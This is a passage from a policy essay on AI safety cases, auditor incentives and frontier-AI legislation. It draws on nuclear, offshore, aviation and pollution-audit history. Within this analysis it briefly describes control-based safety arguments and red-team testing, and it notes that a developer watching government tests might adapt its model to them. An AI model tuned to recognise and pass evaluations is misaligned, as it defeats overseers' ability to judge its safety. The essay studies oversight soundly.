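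*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77*

A case made of five strong parts therefore has almost a one in four chance of being wrong somewhere. That figure is the chance of an error in the case, not the share of users the chatbot fails. If one sub-claim is false, the true failure rate may be slightly or far above the limit.

Sub-claims about one product are rarely independent, since a single flaw in the simulated users could invalidate three of them. The assessor can avoid assuming independence by adding up the doubts. If each of five sub-claims carries a 5% doubt, the total doubt is at most 25%, so overall confidence is at least 75%. If all the doubts had the same cause, overall confidence could be as high as 95%. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the assessor needs 99% confidence in each sub-claim.

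One weak sub-claim affects overall confidence in a safety case more than several strong ones. If confidence is 99% in each of four sub-claims but only 60% in a fifth, about the effect on users, the product is 58%. Making the other four certain would raise it only to 60%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, estimated confidence in part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could take its AI offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, allowing one day to detect it, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. For illustration, they assigned these steps confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and added some doubt about the reasoning that connects them. Multiplying the confidences gave about 20% for the whole claim, while adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. They calculated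 that 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a full safety case would have more components.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough case scores worse than a sketchy one, because every extra claim lowers the total. A company could replace the five sub-claims with the single claim "the chatbot handles crises well", assign it 95% and appear to have the safer product. The numbers are useful for finding the weak part of a case, but a regulator should not use them to rank companies or set a pass mark.

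Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If simulations and adult users' logs each have a 20% chance of misleading the company about long conversations, and these chances are independent, the chance that both mislead it is 4%. But if the same language model grades both, it can miss the same problem in each.

The individual percentages are also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants estimate a probability, compare their reasons and revise. Other people can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over one engineer's hunch. The estimates may still be wrong, since the models may share the same errors.

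### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil and gas industry followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators show in a safety case how they control the major dangers on each installation, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this compulsory.

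Until then, operators had mostly followed detailed design rules. A company could comply with every rule without asking what else could go wrong on its own platform. A safety case makes the company responsible for finding the dangers and explaining its precautions. AI developers are in a similar position, because they know their systems better than any regulator does and few detailed rules exist.

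Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI that might cause a catastrophe. They sort the possible arguments into four types:

| Type | What the developer argues |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting |
| Control | The AI cannot cause the harm because the measures around it would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended |
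| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe |

For an inability argument, a red team lists the ways in which the AI could cause a catastrophe and designs easier tasks that the AI would have to master first. The developer then trains the AI to do those tasks. If it still fails, it probably cannot cause a catastrophe in those ways either. The argument depends on the red team's list being complete, and a user may find a route that the testers missed.

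Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability at first and move down the table as AI becomes more powerful. The developer of a companion chatbot can't start with inability, because any model fluent enough to keep a teenager company can also encourage self-harm. The developer has to argue instead that the model is trustworthy, with some help from filters around it. Clymer and colleagues name two difficulties with such arguments: real use may differ from the tests, and the tests may miss rare inputs that cause bad behaviour. Deference doesn't remove these difficulties, because the developer must first show that the AI advisers are trustworthy.

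Buhl and colleagues also focus on catastrophes. In their illustrative case, the developer must show that its AI has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Testing could not confirm such a figure directly, so the case relies on showing that the AI lacks dangerous abilities. The case includes an allowance for later improvements to the system, and the developer must write a new case if improvements exceed it. This approach would suit chatbots well, since a chatbot company could state in advance which changes would invalidate its case.

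The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers have since helped to write templates and sketches, including an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack capabilities and another about safeguards against misuse. *Safety Cases*, the Institute's overview by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that the method can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and lists open questions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies.

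Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without adopting the method. They mainly object that AI researchers treat a safety case as something to write shortly before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. Safety engineers begin a case when design begins and maintain it until the product is retired.

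They also find technical faults. One AI template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A definition of catastrophe that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage leaves out the psychological harm that a sycophantic model can cause.

The complaint about timing applies strongly to chatbots. If OpenAI had begun a safety case for GPT-4o's sycophantic update at release, it would have looked only at the finished model's test scores. Starting earlier would have required it to explain why it was safe to reward the model for users' approval. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because AI developers know much less about which training decisions keep a model from flattering a desperate user than engineers know about which design decisions keep a wing from breaking.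 For now, AI developers will have to rely on tests of the finished product more than safety engineers would like.

### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone furthest in applying safety cases to AI-controlled machines. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A manufacturer must document a safety case showing that its system can perform the whole task of driving safely, and support it with simulation, track tests and road trials. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring its vehicles after release.

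The rules take two legal forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can adopt into their own law. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the UN Regulation has not yet done so. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

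Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, stresses that the manufacturer has to justify its vehicle's safety with a structured argument. The rules set no single score for a vehicle to reach, so they can cover both a robot taxi and a motorway lorry, but two authorities could disagree about the same case. Under mutual recognition, the first authority's judgment could let the vehicle into many countries. Official guidance on interpreting the rules should reduce such differences, but the forum will not consider it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China is preparing more detailed national rules, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records.

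Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case, but the Act does not prescribe one and leaves the procedure for authorising vehicles to regulations. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which gives executives a personal reason to take the contents of a safety case seriously. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

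Since 2020, a voluntary US standard called UL 4600 has set out how to write and assess a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer must address or explain why they don't apply, but it sets no required mileage or crash rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case is no longer true. For the chatbot, one indicator could be the number of families who report a crisis that the detector missed. A few such reports might be enough to reopen the claim about detection.

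### The Nimrod crash and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The design had put the duct close to places where fuel could collect, a danger that had existed for decades.

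BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to find the fault, and concluded that a careful job would have prevented the crash. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed the work over. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

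Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what everyone already believes. The Nimrod safety case was in one respect worse than having none, because it gave officials a reason to stop looking for hazards.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to set out instead to find ways the system could cause an accident.

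A chatbot example illustrates her objection. An employee asked to support the claim "the chatbot responds safely" might record a score of 100% on single questions and stop testing. A colleague asked to prove the chatbot dangerous would keep talking to it for three hours.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies, of which independent challenge is the most obvious. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to attack the argument itself, much as a red team attacks a model. Clymer and colleagues propose that someone also write a "risk case" against the system, so that reviewers hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason to try the idea on a small scale first, but it doesn't show that an opposing case would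 fail to counter the bias. A more basic problem is that independent reviewers may not do the work. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this didn't help because the adviser did not do the reading.

A second reply is to make authors record defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires a systematic search for them, and a finished case lists each one with its answer. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how authors can also build counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias. In such a case, the expert testers' unease about GPT-4o's sycophantic update would have been an open defeater, and someone would have had to answer it in writing. But authors can still list doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the one that worries them.

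The third reply is to keep the case up to date. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether each case still holds and to withdraw approval if it does not. This matters more for a chatbot than for an aircraft, because chatbots change much more often. Updating works well for dangers that someone is already measuring. Barrett and colleagues point out that it is much harder to show monitoring will catch a harm nobody has thought of, and the case has to account for any remaining doubt about the monitoring.

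None of these measures works if the people who write and review a safety case don't care whether the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted cases that were short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment. A regulator could start by refusing any case that its own staff cannot explain after a day's reading.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

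The British offshore industry shows why the question is hard. It has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the 1992 regulations, but Piper Alpha was the only one in roughly the 25 years before them. If such disasters happened at random once every 25 years on average, the industry would have about a one in four chance of going 34 years without another. Smaller events such as gas leaks are common enough to show a trend, but the government moved offshore safety to a new regulator at about the same time as it introduced the regulations, so a fall in leaks would not show which change had caused it.

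Researchers could get better evidence on whether safety cases work for chatbots, because dangerous replies are much more common than platform fires and testers can measure them without waiting for deaths. A regulator that planned to require safety cases from 40 companies could choose 20 at random to start a year early. Independent testers would then run the same hidden crisis conversations on all 40 products. If the first 20 did no better than the other 20, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the safety cases had not made the products safer.

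## Who checks the evidence

The verdict on a safety case may depend on who chose the reviewer and who pays them. The best experimental evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors measure smoke and waste water.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for inaccurate reports, and could not audit one plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

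Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
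- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. Under the new system, this fell to roughly 5%.

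The plants with the new auditors then polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. A few dishonest firms therefore can't explain the old system's false reports.

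Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Honest evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot encourages dependence far more than honest engineers would about readings from the same chimney, which would make it easier for an evaluator to favor a client.

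### The evaluators in the model bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill on children's chatbots would change evaluators' incentives in some of the same ways.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Researchers, at random | A state agency, from a roster of at least five |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | A central fund, from company fees and public money |
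| Repeat checks | Very few | 20% of readings | None |
| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |

The bill also forbids financial ties between evaluators and the companies they examine, and protects evaluators' employees who raise safety concerns. It requires the agency to publish the reports, so outsiders can compare one evaluator's standards with another's. No evaluator may serve the same company for more than two consecutive cycles. Gujarat's old system had a similar limit, which did not prevent false reports because each plant also chose its next auditor. The limit should work better in the model bill, where the agency chooses the next evaluator.

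The bill's main gap is that nobody repeats the evaluators' work. An assigned evaluator has little reason to favor the company, but earns the same for a hasty evaluation as for a careful one. The agency could have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the evaluations with new scenarios. If an evaluator judges ten chatbots a year and wrongly passes two, repeating two of the ten evaluations at random gives the agency a 38% chance of rechecking at least one of the wrong ones. Over three such years, the chance is 76%.

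Repeat checks should also look for safe chatbots that an evaluator rejected. The public will hear about an approved chatbot that later harms a child, but few people will notice a safe one that was rejected. Paying evaluators for accuracy in both approvals and rejections would correct some of that imbalance.

### What each checker can refuse

An honest checker may still be unable to keep a dangerous product off the market.

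| Who checks | What the checker can refuse | What the company can do then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the developer publishes its own evidence | Nothing | Release the product |
| An auditor whom the company chooses and pays | A favourable report | Look for another auditor |
| An auditor whom the state assigns | A favourable report or, under some laws, a certificate needed for release | Correct the product and apply again |
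| A government authority | Permission to release | Correct the product or go to court |

A checker's independence does not determine whether it can stop a release. Companies choose and pay the EU's notified bodies, but where the law requires an outside certificate, these bodies can keep a product off the market by withholding it. An auditor under California's Adam's Law can report that a chatbot company's safeguards are inadequate but cannot stop the release. China's provincial regulators are independent of the companies but review most reports after launch.

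TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system, could have withheld a certificate but did not find the fault. If an independent auditor without that power had found it, the company might still have released the product. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. The regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

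### Rules for the most capable models

Legislators have tried all four arrangements on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of these rules concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and only some are binding.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Outside auditors | The developer must be able to shut it down |
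| California SB 53 | Law | Optional | No shutdown rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Optional | No shutdown rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Compulsory | No shutdown rule |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The European Commission can order a withdrawal |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Standards for auditors | None |
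| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Outside auditors by 31 December | None that binds |
| US Senate draft | Proposal without a published text | Under negotiation | The government could block a release |
| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Proposal | Evaluators whom the state assigns | The state could suspend training, use or release |

SB 1047 came closest to requiring a built-in safety mechanism. According to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully and promptly. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have already downloaded.

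Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that none of the later state bills it examined required a shutdown capability.

Myrow's public-radio story *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* is dated 6 December 2026 and describes a testing bill that California lawmakers have just passed. It appears to be an old story about SB 1047, because its publisher last changed the text in August 2024 and California's new legislative session did not begin until 7 December 2026.

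After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

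SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could lawfully promise to do almost nothing. A company could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but later removed it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that technology companies had lobbied to weaken the bill.

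*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design the precautions and has the government check their claims. This is sensible while legislators don't know what to require. But a company that chooses its own tests can leave out any it expects to fail, and the government will then learn little from its reports.

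SB 53 would also do little to protect users of companion chatbots. It defines a catastrophe, roughly, as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot harmed hundreds of teenagers one at a time, that would probably not count as a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but generally requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It also lost its requirement for outside evaluation before the governor signed it, according to CSIS. Illinois kept the requirement in its law.

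The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Signatories write a safety report on each model for the EU's AI Office before release. They also bring in independent evaluators, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access to the model. Signatories may skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception saves repeated work on minor updates, but it relies on the developer's own comparison.

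The Commission doesn't have to approve a model before release, but it can run its own evaluations and order a developer to withdraw a model. Its draft rules for those evaluations would allow it to require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this, because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. The same rule would help an agency keep its crisis scenarios secret from a chatbot company.

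California has also started to regulate the auditors. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the state Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, and Newsom signed it in September together with AB 1405, the law on registering AI auditors. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that under SB 813 the state sets qualifications and standards for organisations that want to verify AI systems. Neither law generally requires developers to hire an auditor. The trade publication CIO Dive describes such a system as the first step if legislators later make audits compulsory.

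SB 813 began with a more controversial idea. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that Fathom, the non-profit behind it, wanted states to give companies some legal immunity if voluntary outside testing showed they met safety standards. Immunity would encourage companies to take the tests, but it would also make a favourable report more valuable. A company free to choose its tester would then have the same reason as a Gujarat plant to look for a lenient one.

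### Washington and the December bills

The US government came close to requiring proof of safety in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, then talked about releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". But the executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access. That same month, the government used export controls to bar non-citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model. So it could already restrict a model in an emergency, but only with a tool designed for a different purpose.

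The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

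A Senate draft would go further. Rozen (2026) revealed the talks in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and Stan (2026) summarises the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Another version of the idea would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

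If officials can only block a release, they still have to prove that the model is unsafe. A power to demand proof of safety would shift that burden to the company. The draft would need both powers, because a demand for proof has little effect if the company can release the model without responding.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked senators for government-set standards and compulsory, independent audits. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. It would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

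California's legislators introduced new bills on 7 December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the vetoed AB 1064. Large developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to these developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) adds that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies.

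AB 1 would combine an independent checker with an authority that can act on the findings, which no existing US law on frontier models does. It would still let a developer proceed unless the state stepped in. A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk, and would let the state limit the share that goes to research. Both bills are proposals, and a federal law could override them.

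### How developers' own frameworks score

Since SB 53 relies on companies' own frameworks, the quality of those frameworks matters. Several organisations have graded them, and CSIS collects some of the results:

- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.
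- The Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on promises they made at a 2024 summit. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.
- SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, rates companies' risk management. In its 2025 ratings the best company, Anthropic, scored 35%, and none rose above "weak".

These graders favour stricter rules, so a company might dismiss any one of them. But they used different criteria and all concluded that the industry was doing badly. The scores are more than a year old, and some companies have since revised their frameworks to comply with SB 53 and the EU code.

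The grades mainly measure what companies write down. A company with modest safety practices and thorough documentation can outscore one that tests carefully but publishes little. Low scores are therefore stronger evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' safety than that their models are dangerous. They are still evidence against a law that relies mainly on publication, because such a law works only if companies publish enough for others to judge.

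### Should a government approve AI before release?

In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before any new drug could go on sale.

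One proposal for frontier AI is weaker than the older rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. When a missed deadline permits release, a government can weaken the system by cutting the reviewers' budget.

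*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. The experiments are a large part of the case for approval regulation, because a company that cannot sell a chatbot without a trial will pay for the trial and promptly answer the regulator's questions about it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that doesn't investigate a problem can still release its model.

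Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI. They give four reasons:

- The product is hard to define.
- Nobody can list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities.
- The risks can spread beyond the people who use the product.
- Many organisations share the work of building and running one system.

These objections are strong for a model that might help someone make a weapon, since thieves could steal the model before its release and a check at the point of sale may come too late. The objections are weaker for a companion chatbot aimed at fourteen-year-olds, because its main known harms fall on its users and regulators can name many of those harms. The first and last objections still apply, since a small company may build its chatbot on another developer's model and have no control over updates. Approval is therefore more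 practical for a defined product and group of users than for general-purpose models.

#### Delay

Approval also keeps good products from people who need them. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics reply that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Both sides could be partly right, because a stricter test removes bad products and discourages some good ones.

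Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how good the review is. Suppose a chatbot would prevent five serious crises a month among people with nobody else to talk to, and a review takes four months. The delay costs 20 crises. Suppose too that there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a defect that would seriously injure 500 people before anyone noticed. A review that catches half of such defects prevents, on average,

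*0.1 × 0.5 × 500 = 25 injuries*

and is worth the wait, if a crisis and an injury are equally bad. A review that catches only a quarter prevents 12.5 and does more harm than good. Better tests strengthen the case for approval, while a slow review with poor tests is worse than none.

#### Capture and expertise

Critics of approval also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bien and Prasad (2016), in the medical journal *BMJ*, traced 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the FDA and found that 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. A reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason not to antagonize drug companies, though the finding doesn't show that these reviewers had approved bad drugs.

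Capture also happens outside approval systems, however. Lobbyists helped weaken SB 53 before any regulator could enforce it, and Gujarat's plants captured their auditors without the regulator's involvement. But an approval authority does give companies a single target whose decisions are worth a great deal to them. Publishing the reasons for each decision and carrying out repeat checks like those in Gujarat would make favouritism easier to detect.

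Few people have the skills to assess frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them too. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government might do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. That could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Government assessment would be harder for companion chatbots, which have many more makers and need reviewers who understand adolescents as well as software.

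AI systems would still need monitoring after they are approved and released. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* discusses a proposal by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to give the US Department of Energy a role in approving advanced AI before it reaches the market. The article quotes a researcher named Ho, who urged lawmakers to collect reports of harm as well. Those reports would have more effect if the authority could suspend a licence.

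#### Market entry

Reviews cost small companies more in proportion to their income, and they may burden the first company in a new field most. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the FDA's approval process than the next one. Small companies were also less likely to be first. A seven-month wait matters more to a chatbot company that replaces its model within a year than to the maker of an implant that will sell for a decade.

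FDA approval times for devices depended little on how novel the technology was, but they fell considerably once the agency had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Legislators who want fast approval should therefore have the standards written before the duty to prove safety begins. Companies would then know which tests to run, and reviewers would not have to invent a standard for each application.

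Exempting small companies from evaluation would protect competition, but it would leave out some of the riskiest products. In the tests by Singapore's regulator and its partners, companion apps did far worse than most of the general chatbots from large developers. The model bill instead charges small companies lower fees for the same evaluation and adds public money to the fund. Taxpayers would pay part of the cost, which is easier to justify than letting a fourteen-year-old use an unevaluated companion app because its maker is small.
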